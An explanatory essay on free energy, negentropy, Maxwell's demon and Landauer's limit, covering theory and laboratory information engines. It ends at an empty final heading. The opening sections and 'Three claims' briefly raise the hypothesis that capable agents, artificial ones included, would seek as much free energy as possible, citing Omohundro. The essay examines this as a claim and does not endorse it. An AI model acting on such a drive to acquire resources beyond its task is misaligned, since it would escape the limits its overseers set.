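# Free energy and negentropy: is there one resource that every goal needs?

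## What are free energy and negentropy, and why would every goal need them?

Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or charging a battery. Negentropy, short for negative entropy, measures how far a system is from the most spread-out state it could reach. Both ideas come from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and at a fixed temperature each converts into the other at a known rate. Physical processes use up both, although no known process creates or destroys energy itself.

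Everything anyone does involves physical change, and thermodynamics limits which changes are possible. Some writers on physics, economics and artificial intelligence conclude that free energy, or the negentropy behind it, is the one resource that every goal requires. Some add that capable agents, human or artificial, will therefore want as much of it as they can get.

### Entropy as a count

Suppose a box holds four gas molecules. If we track only whether each molecule is in the left or right half, there are sixteen possible arrangements. One has all four molecules on the left, and six have two on each side. Physicists call each arrangement a microstate. A macrostate is a description that can cover several microstates, such as "two on each side". If those microstates are equally likely, the entropy of the macrostate is the logarithm of their number, measured in bits when the logarithm is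 base 2. "All four on the left" has an entropy of 0 bits, "two on each side" about 2.6 bits, and "anywhere at all" 4 bits.

The standard formula for entropy is S = k log W, where W is the number of microstates and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The constant converts a count into the units engineers use for heat, and one bit equals k ln 2. The logarithm is there partly for convenience, as Bawden and Robinson explain in *A few exciting words* (2014). Two boxes with 16 arrangements each have 16 × 16 arrangements together, and the logarithm lets us add their entropies (4 bits plus 4 bits) instead of multiplying the counts. The formula is on Ludwig Boltzmann's tombstone in Vienna, though Max Planck wrote it in this form.

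If the four molecules move freely, they will all be on the left one-sixteenth of the time. For a hundred molecules the fraction is about one in 10³⁰, and a litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. The second law of thermodynamics, that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, rests on odds like these. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boltzmann's Work in Statistical Physics*, Boltzmann claimed in 1866 to have proved the law from mechanics, but thirty years later he held that it depended essentially on probability.

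Negentropy is the maximum entropy a system could have under its constraints, minus the entropy it actually has. Four molecules confined to the left half of a box have 4 bits of negentropy relative to being free to move anywhere in it, and they have none once they have spread out. A bucket of still, lukewarm water in a lukewarm room has almost no negentropy if its constraints allow only chemical reactions, but its hydrogen nuclei could in principle fuse into heavier ones. *Life, gravity and the second law of thermodynamics* (Lineweaver and Egan, 2008) explains that the early universe cooled too fast to fuse its hydrogen into iron, which left ordinary matter with low nuclear entropy. The bucket's negentropy therefore depends on whether anyone can make fusion happen.

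If someone wants all four molecules on the left, and the molecules could start anywhere, the entropy of the gas has to fall by 4 bits. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least 4 bits must go somewhere else that has room for them, such as the walls or the air outside. Negentropy measures this room for more entropy. A world already at maximum entropy would have none, and nobody could get anything done. Building a house or tidying a desk also lowers entropy in one place and raises it elsewhere, on a larger scale. Some goals don't require this. Someone who wants a drop of ink to spread evenly through a glass of water only has to wait.

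### Work, heat and free energy

Work is energy that moves in an ordered, controllable form, as when a piston pushes or a weight rises. Heat is energy that moves in a disordered form, and it carries entropy with it. A small amount of heat Q entering a body at absolute temperature T raises the body's entropy by Q/T. A joule of heat therefore adds more entropy to a cold body than to a hot one.

A bath, in this vocabulary, means surroundings so large that they absorb heat without changing temperature; the ocean is near enough. A reservoir is a bounded store that an agent can draw down, such as a battery, a hot tank or a star. (Many textbooks say "heat reservoir" where they mean a bath.)

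Suppose a system with internal energy U and entropy S sits in a bath at temperature T. How much work can it deliver? Energy conservation makes the work W equal to the energy the system gives up plus any heat Q it draws from the bath. Drawing that heat lowers the bath's entropy by Q/T, and the second law allows this only if the system's own entropy rises by at least as much. So Q can be no larger than T times the rise in S, and it follows that

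W ≤ (U − TS) before − (U − TS) after.

The Helmholtz free energy is F = U − TS, and the most work the system can deliver is the amount by which F falls. Chemists working at constant pressure use the closely related Gibbs free energy. Lineweaver and Egan compare U to money in the bank and TS to the fee for withdrawing it, a comparison that is fair for many systems but misleading for a gas.

A litre of air at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, sits behind a piston in a two-litre cylinder with a vacuum on the other side. If the piston moves slowly, the air can do up to about 70 joules of work as it expands to fill the cylinder. The air's energy stays practically the same because its temperature doesn't change, and all the energy for the work comes in as heat from the surroundings. The expansion uses up negentropy, because each of the air's 2.4 × 10²² molecules was on a known side of the cylinder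 and could now be on either, a loss of one bit per molecule. Dividing the work by the number of bits gives kT ln 2 per bit, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. This is also Landauer's limit, the least heat released when a computer erases a random bit.

The conversion is general, provided one counts the system and its bath together. If any store of free energy runs down in a bath at temperature T without doing work, the total entropy rises by the free energy lost divided by T. This holds for batteries and raised weights as well as for compressed air. While T stays fixed, joules of free energy and bits of negentropy are therefore two units for measuring the same store, as kilometres and miles are for distance.

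The number of joules each bit can deliver depends on the temperature of the bath. At 150 kelvin, the same expansion, with the same number of bits, delivers only 35 joules. A raised weight that stores 70 joules still delivers 70, but those joules now correspond to twice as many bits. The weight, which was worth the same as the air at room temperature, is therefore worth twice as much as the air in the colder bath.

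### Two tanks of water

Two insulated tanks each hold a tonne of water, one just below 100 °C and the other just above 0 °C, and no heat bath is available. If a copper bar connects them, both end up at 50 °C. The total energy is unchanged, but an engine can no longer extract work from the tanks because there is no temperature difference left to drive it.

To see how much has gone, put an engine between the tanks in place of the bar. Some of the heat leaving the hot tank becomes work and the rest enters the cold one. Herbert Callen derives the best possible result in *Reversible Processes and the Maximum Work Theorem*, a chapter of his thermodynamics textbook. The ideal engine leaves total entropy unchanged. It brings two bodies of equal heat capacity C, starting at T₁ and T₂, to a common temperature of √(T₁T₂), and it delivers work of

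C(T₁ + T₂ − 2√(T₁T₂)).

In teaching notes, McGovern (2004) applies this calculation to iron blocks at 100 °C and 0 °C. Both finish at 46 °C, and only 14 per cent of the heat that leaves the hot block becomes work. The percentage is the same for water. The two tanks yield about 33 million joules of work, enough to lift one tank's water more than three kilometres. The final temperature is 46 °C rather than 50 °C because some of the energy left as work.

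The copper bar turns all of that into dissipation, an irreversible rise in total entropy, here about 10²⁸ bits.

If a river at 10 °C runs past the tanks, it can serve as a bath. The mixed water at 50 °C could do no work without the river, but with it can drive an engine that delivers up to 22 million joules. The unmixed tanks could have delivered 50 million. Joining them with the bar therefore wastes about 29 million joules of work with the river there and 33 million without it, although the entropy created is the same. The free energy in a store and the amount an accident wastes both depend on the surroundings.

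### The Earth's trade in photons

The Earth also depends on a temperature difference. *Thermodynamics of the climate system* (Physics Today, 2022), by the climate scientists Martin Singh and Morgan O'Neill, describes how the Earth radiates energy to space almost as fast as it absorbs it from the Sun. The Earth therefore keeps almost none of this energy, but it benefits because the sunlight it absorbs can do more work than the heat it radiates.

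Sunlight comes from a surface at about 5,760 kelvin, while the Earth radiates as a body at about 255 kelvin. The average energy of a photon is proportional to the temperature of its source, so the Earth must emit about twenty infrared photons to shed the energy of one solar photon. Lineweaver and Egan point out that the entropy of such radiation increases with the number of photons, so the Earth exports roughly twenty times the entropy it takes in. This net export of entropy lets plants build sugar and people build houses without breaking the second law.

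Very little of the margin goes to anything that useful. Singh and O'Neill report that absorbing, reflecting and emitting radiation are the largest source of entropy on the planet. They attribute 60 to 80 per cent of the atmosphere's non-radiative entropy production to evaporation, freezing and melting, and the mixing of moist and dry air, and another 5 to 15 per cent to friction in the winds.

### From Boltzmann to Bostrom

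As early as 1886, in a lecture that Lineweaver and Egan quote, Boltzmann argued that life is "a struggle for entropy", which the flow of energy from the hot Sun to the cold Earth makes available. He said living things do not compete for raw materials, which are abundant, or for energy, which every warm body contains. His wording has the sign backwards, since organisms need to get rid of entropy.

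Schrödinger (1944) gave the correct sign in *What is Life?*: "What an organism feeds upon is negative entropy." He mocked restaurants that print calories on the menu, because an adult's energy content stays constant and any calorie is as good as another. After other physicists objected, he wrote in a note to a later edition that he would have discussed free energy, the more familiar notion, if he had been writing for them alone. He had avoided the term because he thought lay readers would ignore the word "free" and think only of energy.

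In the same note, Schrödinger accepted an objection from the physicist Francis Simon, who had pointed out that order cannot explain why people eat organic compounds and not charcoal. To a physicist, charcoal together with the oxygen to burn it is also highly ordered. Schrödinger took back his joke about menus and explained that a body gets rid of surplus entropy by giving off heat, so food has to replace the energy. Charcoal holds plenty of free energy, but the human gut cannot use it.

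The French-born physicist Léon Brillouin shortened the phrase to "negentropy". Thomas (1985), in *Léon Nicolas Brillouin*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, recounts how Brillouin built a general principle on Claude Shannon's idea that information is related to entropy. Brillouin (1953), in *The Negentropy Principle of Information*, counted information as a negative term in a system's total entropy, and argued that any gain in information requires a larger increase in entropy elsewhere. Wilson (1968), in *Entropy, not Negentropy*, complained that Brillouin's own work had confused the two ideas before biologists borrowed them.

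Schrödinger put a minus sign in front of entropy. For a resource, it is better to measure how far entropy is below its maximum, because that difference reaches zero when there is nothing left to use. J. Willard Gibbs had marked this difference on a diagram in 1873 and called it "capacity for entropy".

The idea became a slogan outside physics. In *Energies* (1999), Vaclav Smil wrote that "Energy is the only universal currency", because stars, plants and civilizations all depend on turning one form of energy into another. This cannot be literally true, since the two tanks lose all their ability to do work but none of their energy. The claim is much more defensible if it is about free energy. The publisher's description of Smil's *Energy and Civilization* repeats the slogan and adds a different, more modest claim, that energy is "necessary for getting anything done".

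The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied the idea at the scale of galaxies. His essay on what is lost by delaying space colonization opens with suns heating empty rooms while "our great common endowment of negentropy" degrades. But he set aside an estimate of the loss based on the rate of entropy increase, because no known technology could use all that entropy. Instead, he multiplied the number of stars by the computing power that each might support.

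The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain also uses the term "free energy", but for a different, statistical quantity that shares some mathematics with the thermodynamic one. It is a bound on how improbable an organism's sensory data are under its model of the world.

### Three claims

The slogans combine three claims that can be true or false separately: every goal needs some free energy, free energy can be converted into any other resource, and more of it is always better. Nearly every recipe uses some water, but it doesn't follow that a cook can turn water into flour or should want as much water as she can get.

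The first claim is that achieving any goal uses up some free energy. This is stricter than saying that every goal needs free energy, because energy can be needed without being used up. Raising a weight, for example, transfers free energy to the weight, where it stays available. Free energy is used up only when it dissipates. The claim would be false if an agent could achieve even one goal, from noticing what to do through to finishing, while leaving total entropy unchanged. If real processes can get arbitrarily close to zero entropy increase without reaching it, the claim is true, but the amounts of free energy used up may be too small to matter.

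The second claim is that free energy or negentropy is one currency into which all physical means can be converted. A currency here is a single quantity that can be exchanged between uses and whose amount alone determines what an agent can do. The claim would be refuted if two stores held equal amounts but one allowed something that the other could not, whatever trades the agent made. An agent with plenty of free energy that lacked some chemical element, and could not make or fetch it, would be a counterexample. Simon's charcoal is not quite a counterexample, because a person with a power station and a greenhouse can turn charcoal into lettuce. The changing exchange rate between joules and bits doesn't settle the matter either, since a defender can reply by specifying the heat bath, whose temperature sets the rate.

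The third claim is that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire as much free energy as it can. Acquiring it would then be an instrumental goal, one the agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro lists free energy among the few resources that such agents would seek. To refute the claim, a critic would have to find a wide range of goals for which more free energy stops helping beyond some point, or for which getting more uses more resources than it provides. A single counterexample would not be enough, because the claim covers only "almost any" goal.

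## Can information be used as fuel?

The litre of air behind a piston did 70 joules of work because all its molecules started on one side of the cylinder. Suppose instead that they start spread through both halves, which are separated by a wall with a small door. Someone who could see each molecule coming might collect them all on one side by opening and shutting the door at the right moments. The air could then do 70 joules of work, with heat from the room as the only source of energy.

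In 1867, the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny intelligent being that controls which molecules pass between two chambers. *Maxwell's Demon Can Extract Energy From Hidden Memories, Study Finds* (Starr, 2026) describes how the being lets only fast molecules through one way and only slow ones the other, so one chamber warms, the other cools, and an engine could run on the difference. Maxwell wanted to show that the second law has "only a statistical certainty", but his demon raised a harder problem, because information seems to be a fuel, and perhaps a free one, if knowing where molecules are lets someone turn heat into work.

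### The Szilard engine

In 1929 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard reduced the problem to a single molecule. It moves about in a box of volume V, in contact with a bath at temperature T. The demon then works through a cycle:

1. It slides a thin partition into the middle of the box, which takes practically no work and traps the molecule in one half.
2. It observes which half the molecule is in.
3. It ties a weight to the partition, on whichever side lets the molecule lift the weight by pushing the partition into the empty half.
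4. When the partition reaches the end of the box, the demon takes it out, and the molecule is free to roam as before.

A single molecule in a volume v exerts an average pressure of kT/v. If the partition moves slowly, heat from the bath keeps the molecule's temperature constant, and the work it does is

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2.

The demon learned one bit, left or right, and used it to extract kT ln 2 of work. At 300 kelvin this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the same amount that each molecule of air contributed behind the piston. The cycle appears to turn heat from a single bath entirely into work, any number of times, which would break the second law.

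### Who pays for the bit?

For decades most physicists thought the demon had to dissipate energy when it made a measurement. Brillouin reasoned that it would need at least one photon energetic enough to stand out from the thermal radiation inside the box, and that supplying this photon would take more energy than the engine could extract. The mathematician John von Neumann said in a 1949 lecture that every elementary act of information dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy. Szilard is usually credited with the same view, but Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, points out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that Szilard was ambiguous. In most of his paper, Szilard seems to attribute the dissipation to measurement, but in the detailed mathematics at the end he attributes it to resetting the apparatus.

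Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, concluded that the need to reset its memory prevents the demon from violating the second law. His demon's memory has a blank state and two others, "left" and "right". The table tracks the entropy through one cycle, in bits, for someone who knows the procedure but not the outcome. For the molecule, it counts only which half of the box it is in.

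| Stage | Molecule | Memory | Molecule and memory together | Change in bath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition in place | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After measurement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After expansion | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| After erasure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Measurement leaves the joint entropy of the molecule and the memory at one bit, because the two now match and only two combinations are possible. The second law therefore doesn't require measurement to release any heat. During the expansion, the bath loses one bit of entropy along with the heat that becomes work. The molecule can then be anywhere in the box, so the demon's memory no longer matches its position and holds one random bit. Erasing that bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat (Landauer's limit), which takes at least as much work as the engine produced.

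Bennett also described a measuring device that could work with this little dissipation, a magnet so small that it can point only up or down. A sideways magnetic field removes the barrier between the two directions, so that even a slightly magnetic particle in one half of the box can tip the magnet. As the field slowly fades, the magnet settles pointing up or down, which records which half the particle is in. The slower the process, the less energy it dissipates, with no minimum above zero.

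This works only if the magnet starts in a known state. If it still holds an old random bit, the measurement overwrites that bit, and the demon must use up free energy at that point. Bennett still thought it important to attribute this loss to the overwriting. Otherwise people would conclude that all copying must use up free energy, when copying onto blank memory need not.

### Does this defence assume the second law?

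The philosophers of science John Earman and John Norton attacked this line of argument in a two-part article of 1998 and 1999. Jeffrey Bub restates their dilemma in *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation*. If the demon is a physical system that obeys the second law, the law is already safe without a theory of information. If the demon does not obey the law, no principle about information can stop it. Landauer assumed the second law when he derived the minimum heat released by erasing information, as *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory* also objects, so using that result to defend the law is circular.

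Earman and Norton also proposed a demon that seems never to erase a random bit. Its program has two branches, one for each side of the box. In the "right" branch, the memory is known to read "right", and changing a known state to "left" should dissipate no energy. Both branches therefore end with the memory reading "left", ready to start again. In his *Notes*, Bennett replies that the erasure happens where the two branches rejoin. Both lead back to the same first instruction, so the machine's state no longer records which branch it came from.

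Bennett concedes that his critics raise the main dilemma "with some justice". He still defends the erasure argument as an explanation of exactly where the demon fails, because anyone who hears about the demon wants to know this and several eminent physicists had gotten it wrong.

I think the argument has a little more independent support than that concession suggests. Under the basic laws of motion, two distinct microstates never evolve into the same one. If a memory that could have been in either of two states always ends up in the same state, the difference must be preserved somewhere else, such as in the motion of molecules in the bath. This step relies on mechanics, not the second law. But deriving the figure of kT ln 2 of heat requires assuming that the bath starts in thermal equilibrium, a statistical assumption much like the one behind the second law.

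According to the survey *Maxwell's Demon* (2026), Earman and Norton also object that nobody has proved in general, without assuming the second law, that erasing information must dissipate heat. They add that random thermal motion would disrupt the delicate measurements these thought experiments need. Both objections matter to anyone looking for an exception to the law. They do much less to weaken the claim that every goal uses up free energy, because that claim already assumes the second law.

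### What a measurement is worth

Real measurements contain errors, and real engines may start and finish with different amounts of free energy. Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, derived a limit that covers both. For a system in a bath at temperature T,

W ≤ (F before − F after) + kT × I.

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which the measurement reduces uncertainty about the system. It is in nats, and one bit is ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. Without a measurement, I is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary limit on work. The Szilard engine reaches the new limit exactly if its left-or-right measurement is perfect.

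Suppose the demon's detector is wrong one time in ten. Its reading then carries 0.53 bits of information, and the engine can deliver at most 0.53 kT ln 2 of work per cycle on average. The demon can reach this limit by stopping the partition when the side it believes holds the molecule has grown to nine-tenths of the box. If it pushed the partition all the way to the end of the box, each wrong reading would lead it to compress the molecule into almost no space, which would take a huge amount of work.

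*Minimal Energy Cost for Thermodynamic Information Processing* (2008), by the same authors, sets a lower limit on the energy the demon needs. Measuring and erasing together take at least kT × I, which cancels the gain. How that energy is split between the two steps depends on how the memory is built.

This second bound is easy to overlook. Sagawa and Ueda also showed that an engine running between a hot and a cold bath can beat the Carnot limit, the highest efficiency the second law allows such an engine, if it uses measurements. Take baths at 600 and 300 kelvin and an engine that draws 20 × 10⁻²¹ joules from the hot one. At the Carnot limit, the engine turns half of that, 10 × 10⁻²¹ joules, into work. One bit of information raises the possible work to 12.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. After a feature in Physics Today presented a formula of this kind, the physicist Dmitri Averin explained in a letter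 to the magazine, *Demon in the details* (2016), that the formula describes a cycle that returns the engine to its starting state but leaves the detector's memory full. Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin takes 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which brings the net work back to 10 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### Blank memory as fuel

The demon does gain something if it starts with blank memory and fills it up. The memory could be a set of small boxes, each with one molecule and a partition, where a molecule on the left stands for zero. If every box holds a zero, the demon doesn't have to measure anything. Each molecule can push its partition to the right and do kT ln 2 of work using heat from the bath, after which its bit is random. Reversing the process takes kT ln 2 of work per box to squeeze the molecules back to the left, which blanks the memory and returns the heat to the bath. Bennett concluded that a tape of N zeros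 can do NkT ln 2 of work as it becomes random.

The fuel is therefore the blankness of the memory, which a disk full of random data lacks. Bennett's other examples show that a tape's value as fuel also depends on what its owner knows. A tape holding the binary digits of pi looks random, but a reversible computer could turn it into zeros using almost no energy and then use it as fuel. A tape of coin tosses is useless as fuel to anyone without a second copy. Seven identical copies of the same random tape provide as much fuel as six blank ones, because subtracting one copy from each of the others turns those six into zeros and leaves only the first random.

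These exchanges support the idea of a single resource, since blank memory, compressed air and raised weights all convert into one another at a known rate. One complication is that only someone who recognizes the digits can use the pi tape as N bits of fuel. Bennett also notes that no general procedure can find the shortest description of a given string.

The amounts of energy are tiny. A blank gigabyte is 8 × 10⁹ bits and can yield about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules at 300 kelvin, enough to lift a mosquito about a thousandth of a millimetre. Matching the roughly 50,000 joules in a phone battery would take more than a quarter of a million blank gigabytes for every person alive.

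Ordinary memory is such a poor fuel because it uses a great many atoms for each bit. The litre of compressed air, with one bit per molecule, is equivalent to three trillion blank gigabytes. A solid made of atoms as light as carbon, with one blank bit in each, would hold about 140 kilojoules per kilogram, similar to a lead-acid car battery. Brinkman (2026), in *Making information engines do useful work*, sees a path to such "information-based batteries" in topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity only on their surfaces. But burning a carbon atom releases over 200 times as much energy as one blank bit can deliver, and blanking the battery takes work, so it would store energy rather than be a new source of it.

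### Information engines in the laboratory

In *Information heat engine*, Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) reported the first working demon of Szilard's type. They pinned a joined pair of plastic beads, each 287 nanometres wide, to a glass surface in liquid so that the pair could rotate. Electric fields made the rotation like movement on a spiral staircase. Random kicks from the liquid usually sent the beads down the staircase and occasionally up. Every 44 milliseconds a camera and computer checked the beads' angle, and if they had reached a chosen region, the computer switched the fields to stop them slipping back.

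With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measuring and switching, the beads climbed. In each cycle they used 0.22 nats of information to gain 0.062 kT more free energy than the switching put in, which is an efficiency of 28 per cent. With long delays, the information was out of date by the time of the switch, and the beads fell.

Koski, Maisi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental realization of a Szilard engine with a single electron*, came much closer to the ideal cycle. They cooled two tiny metal islands to about 0.1 kelvin and let one extra electron hop between them. They located the electron with a detector, trapped it by quickly changing the voltage, then slowly returned the voltage to its original value, which drew heat from the metal. Over 2,944 cycles, the engine extracted an average of 0.75 kT ln 2 per cycle, and about 0.9 kT ln 2 in cycles where the feedback worked correctly.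 Without the measurement, each cycle would have consumed an average of 1.55 kT ln 2. One bit could yield only 10⁻²⁴ joules in this apparatus, some 3,000 times less than at room temperature.

Some later engines have higher reported efficiencies, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. *Lossless Brownian information engine* (2018) describes a trapped particle that turned 98.5 per cent of the available information into work. "Available" leaves out information that the engine's design cannot use, whereas the 28 per cent for the beads counts all of it. *An information circuit driven by a skyrmion Maxwell's demon* (2026) reports a conversion efficiency of 23.6 per cent in an experiment with skyrmions, which are tiny whirls of magnetization. In principle the efficiency approaches 100 per cent as the flow of information approaches zero, but the engine would then do almost no work.

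Wei, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine*, reached 59.1 per cent with a single calcium ion. Their result is weaker evidence for information as fuel, because the measurement itself added energy to the ion. They also accounted for the energy needed to reset the memory by calculating it, without carrying out the reset, and they prepared the ion again after measuring it because the readout heated it.

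Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field in *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines* and found that most of these machines lose the energy they extract as heat because nothing is attached to collect it. *Piston-Like Information Engine I*, by Goerlich, Pollack and colleagues (2025), described an exception at the end of that year. The team used eight microscopic particles in a box with walls of laser light. A wall can move inwards without doing work whenever the strip beside it happens to be empty. Halving the box in this way stores 7.26 kT, a figure the team calculated from the pressure at each stage of compression. When they opened the compressed box, the escaping particles did 3.16 kT of mechanical work pushing a larger bead.

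All these efficiencies leave out most of the energy needed to run the demon. The beads on the staircase gained energy at a rate of about 6 × 10⁻²¹ watts. If the camera and computer together ran on 100 watts, the demon used more than 10²² times as much power as it delivered. Toyabe and colleagues suggested a more realistic use in delivering energy to nanomachines that nobody can drive directly. Something similar may already happen in cells. Some researchers interpret kinesin, a protein that carries cargo, as a Maxwell's demon that exploits the random motion around it.

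## What is the least energy a computation can use?

Bennett traced the demon's unavoidable heat to one step, erasing a random bit. Ordinary computers erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so when it outputs 0, there is no record of which of the other three input pairs it received. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that losing information in this way must release at least kT ln 2 of heat for each random bit.

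Landauer's limit is a limit on heat, and releasing heat does not always use up free energy. So even if every computation had to release at least this much heat, it would not follow that every goal that takes some thought uses up free energy.

### Where kT ln 2 comes from

Suppose a memory holds N independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and someone wants to set them all to 0. Beforehand the memory has 2ᴺ possible states, so its entropy is N ln 2 in units of k. Afterwards it has one possible state and no entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so at least N ln 2 must turn up somewhere else. A bath at temperature T that takes in heat Q gains entropy Q/T, and if all the entropy goes there,

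Q ≥ NkT ln 2.

If the memory has the same energy before and after, conservation of energy means that the heat must come from an equal amount of work done on the memory. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, the physicist describes the result as little more than the definition of temperature, which is the exchange rate between energy and entropy.

The formula applies only to bits that are random to whoever erases them, and only a very slow process can reach the minimum. It also assumes that the entropy ends up in a heat bath. Riedel points out that a computer's idle parts can absorb some of the entropy, but only a finite amount. In a few unusual settings, erasure can use angular momentum instead of energy.

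The energy needed to erase a bit also depends on the shape of the memory. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which erasing a bit took less than kT ln 2 because the memory's two states were not alike. If the state for 0 gives a particle more room than the state for 1, a particle sent to 0 keeps more of its entropy, so less has to go into the heat bath.

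### Random data and known data

The simplest memory is a particle that can sit in either of two wells with a barrier between them. The left well stands for 0 and the right for 1. To erase the bit, one lowers the barrier so that the particle can wander between the wells, pushes it slowly to the left, raises the barrier and stops pushing.

If the bit is random and the push is slow enough, the memory loses one bit of entropy and the bath gains one, so total entropy stays the same. The erasure is then thermodynamically reversible, although it is logically irreversible because nobody can tell from the final 0 what the old value was. The work can be recovered by using the blank bit as fuel.

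Suppose the eraser has a record that the bit is 1 but follows the same procedure. This memory starts with no entropy. When the barrier drops, the particle spreads over both wells and gains one bit of entropy without doing any work. The push then moves that entropy into the bath. The heat is again kT ln 2, but this time total entropy has risen and the free energy has been lost. Someone who used the record could have moved the particle to the other well with almost no work.

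In *The Landauer Limit and Thermodynamics of Biological Systems*, Wolpert and Grochow quote a 2003 passage in which Bennett makes this distinction. They object that a bit's value is known before a computer erases it, since the computer would otherwise be useless. If so, ordinary computers nearly always erase in the wasteful way.

Erasing two copies of a random bit separately also wastes energy. The copies have only one bit of entropy between them, so this releases twice as much heat as necessary. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues use a similar example in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?* (2024) and conclude that logical and thermodynamic reversibility are completely independent.

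Landauer's limit is weaker support than it looks for the claim that every goal uses up free energy, because erasing a random bit stores free energy in the memory. That free energy is lost when new data overwrites the blank bit without anyone collecting the work it could provide.

### Tests on single bits

Nobody tested the limit for fifty years, because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. Physicists eventually got around this by tracking a particle's path and calculating the work and heat from the known forces on it at each moment.

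Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe in full an experiment that they and three colleagues first reported in 2012. They held a glass bead, two thousandths of a millimetre wide, in water with a laser that switched between two spots 10,000 times a second. This created two wells, and which well the bead sat in stored one bit. At full laser power, the barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, and the bead would have crossed it about once in 50 minutes. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier was about 2 kT, moved the water past the bead to drag it towards one well, and turned the laser up again. They did this a few hundred times at each speed, starting half the runs in each well.

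The average heat fell as the erasure got slower, and a curve fitted to the results levelled off at 0.72 kT, compared with the predicted 0.69 kT. Individual measurements were uncertain by about 0.15 kT. Some runs released less heat than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat. This is possible because the limit applies to the average.

The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong well, and the team averaged only the runs that ended in the right one. This matters because a procedure that succeeds with probability p removes less entropy, and its limit is lower:

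Q ≥ kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

At 95 per cent success, that is only 0.49 kT.

In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) avoided the problem with a barrier of 13 kT. A computer created virtual wells by locating a fluorescent particle in a camera image every 10 milliseconds and applying the electric force that real wells would have exerted on it. The work for a complete erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT.

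They also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without pushing the particle to one side. The particle ended up in either well at random, and the work was 0.05 ± 0.03 kT, close to the predicted zero. The control also destroyed whatever the memory had held, so making data unreadable need not take any work, although resetting the memory to a standard state does.

Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, tested something closer to a real memory. They made an array of identical magnets less than 100 nanometres across, each with more than 10,000 atomic spins acting together, and reset them by slowly changing a magnetic field in two directions. They used reflected laser light to measure how the magnetization lagged behind the field, and calculated the energy lost from that lag. The loss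 was 1.45 ± 0.35 kT at room temperature, and 1.0 ± 0.22 kT in a second set of runs at 300 to 400 kelvin. The first figure is about twice the limit and slightly more than two standard deviations above it. Hong and colleagues attribute most of the excess to slight misalignment between the magnets. Their result rules out a much larger minimum but doesn't confirm the factor of ln 2 as precisely as the feedback trap does.

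Quantum tests have been less direct. *Single-atom demonstration of quantum Landauer principle* (2018) used one trapped ion and found that the principle holds once correlations between the ion and its surroundings are included. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime*, Aimet, Tajik and colleagues (2024) abruptly separated two linked clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms instead of erasing a bit. They treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its environment, and tracked the entropy and energy of each. The results agreed with a general equation that relates a system's change in entropy to the energy it gives its surroundings. But very little energy moved in this experiment, so it tests the equation and provides almost no evidence about the minimum heat.

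A quantum computer has to keep resetting the bits in which it records errors. *Reinforcement Learning Control of Information Erasure in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) calculates the heat released by resetting one such bit, whose upper state has 7.74 kT more energy than its lower one. A random bit is in the upper state half the time, so the reset releases 3.87 kT on average. Landauer's minimum is 0.69 kT, so the other 3.18 kT is excess.

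*Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (Neuser, Xuereb and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasing a quantum bit takes the same minimum energy in principle as erasing an ordinary bit, and that ordinary bits are easier to erase when time and control are limited. The majority state of a huge number of particles determines an ordinary bit's value, so one brief nudge to all of them at once can make that value almost certain. A quantum bit needs a long series of precisely timed interactions to become as reliable.

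### The cost of haste

Erasing quickly takes extra work. In the slow experiments, the excess over kT ln 2 is inversely proportional to the time taken. For the glass bead, it was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds.

The extra energy needed to erase a bit quickly depends on the device. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a tiny springboard that vibrates about 1,090 times a second in air, with electric forces that give its tip two energy wells. Slow erasures came within 1 per cent of Landauer's limit. According to the fitted curves, getting within 0.1 kT of the limit would take about 80 seconds with the bead and about 40 milliseconds with the springboard.

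When an erasure takes less than about two milliseconds, the springboard has no time to pass its heat to the air. Squeezing its random motion into half the space then doubles its temperature and takes at least kT of work instead of 0.69 kT. The team used an evolutionary algorithm to train neural networks to move the wells efficiently. For an erasure lasting one vibration, the resulting schedule needed a quarter of the work of the hand-designed one and failed less than 1 per cent of the time.

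None of these experiments found a fixed minimum for the excess. Erasing in a finite time uses up some extra free energy, but erasing more slowly can make the extra as small as desired.

### Has anyone proved it?

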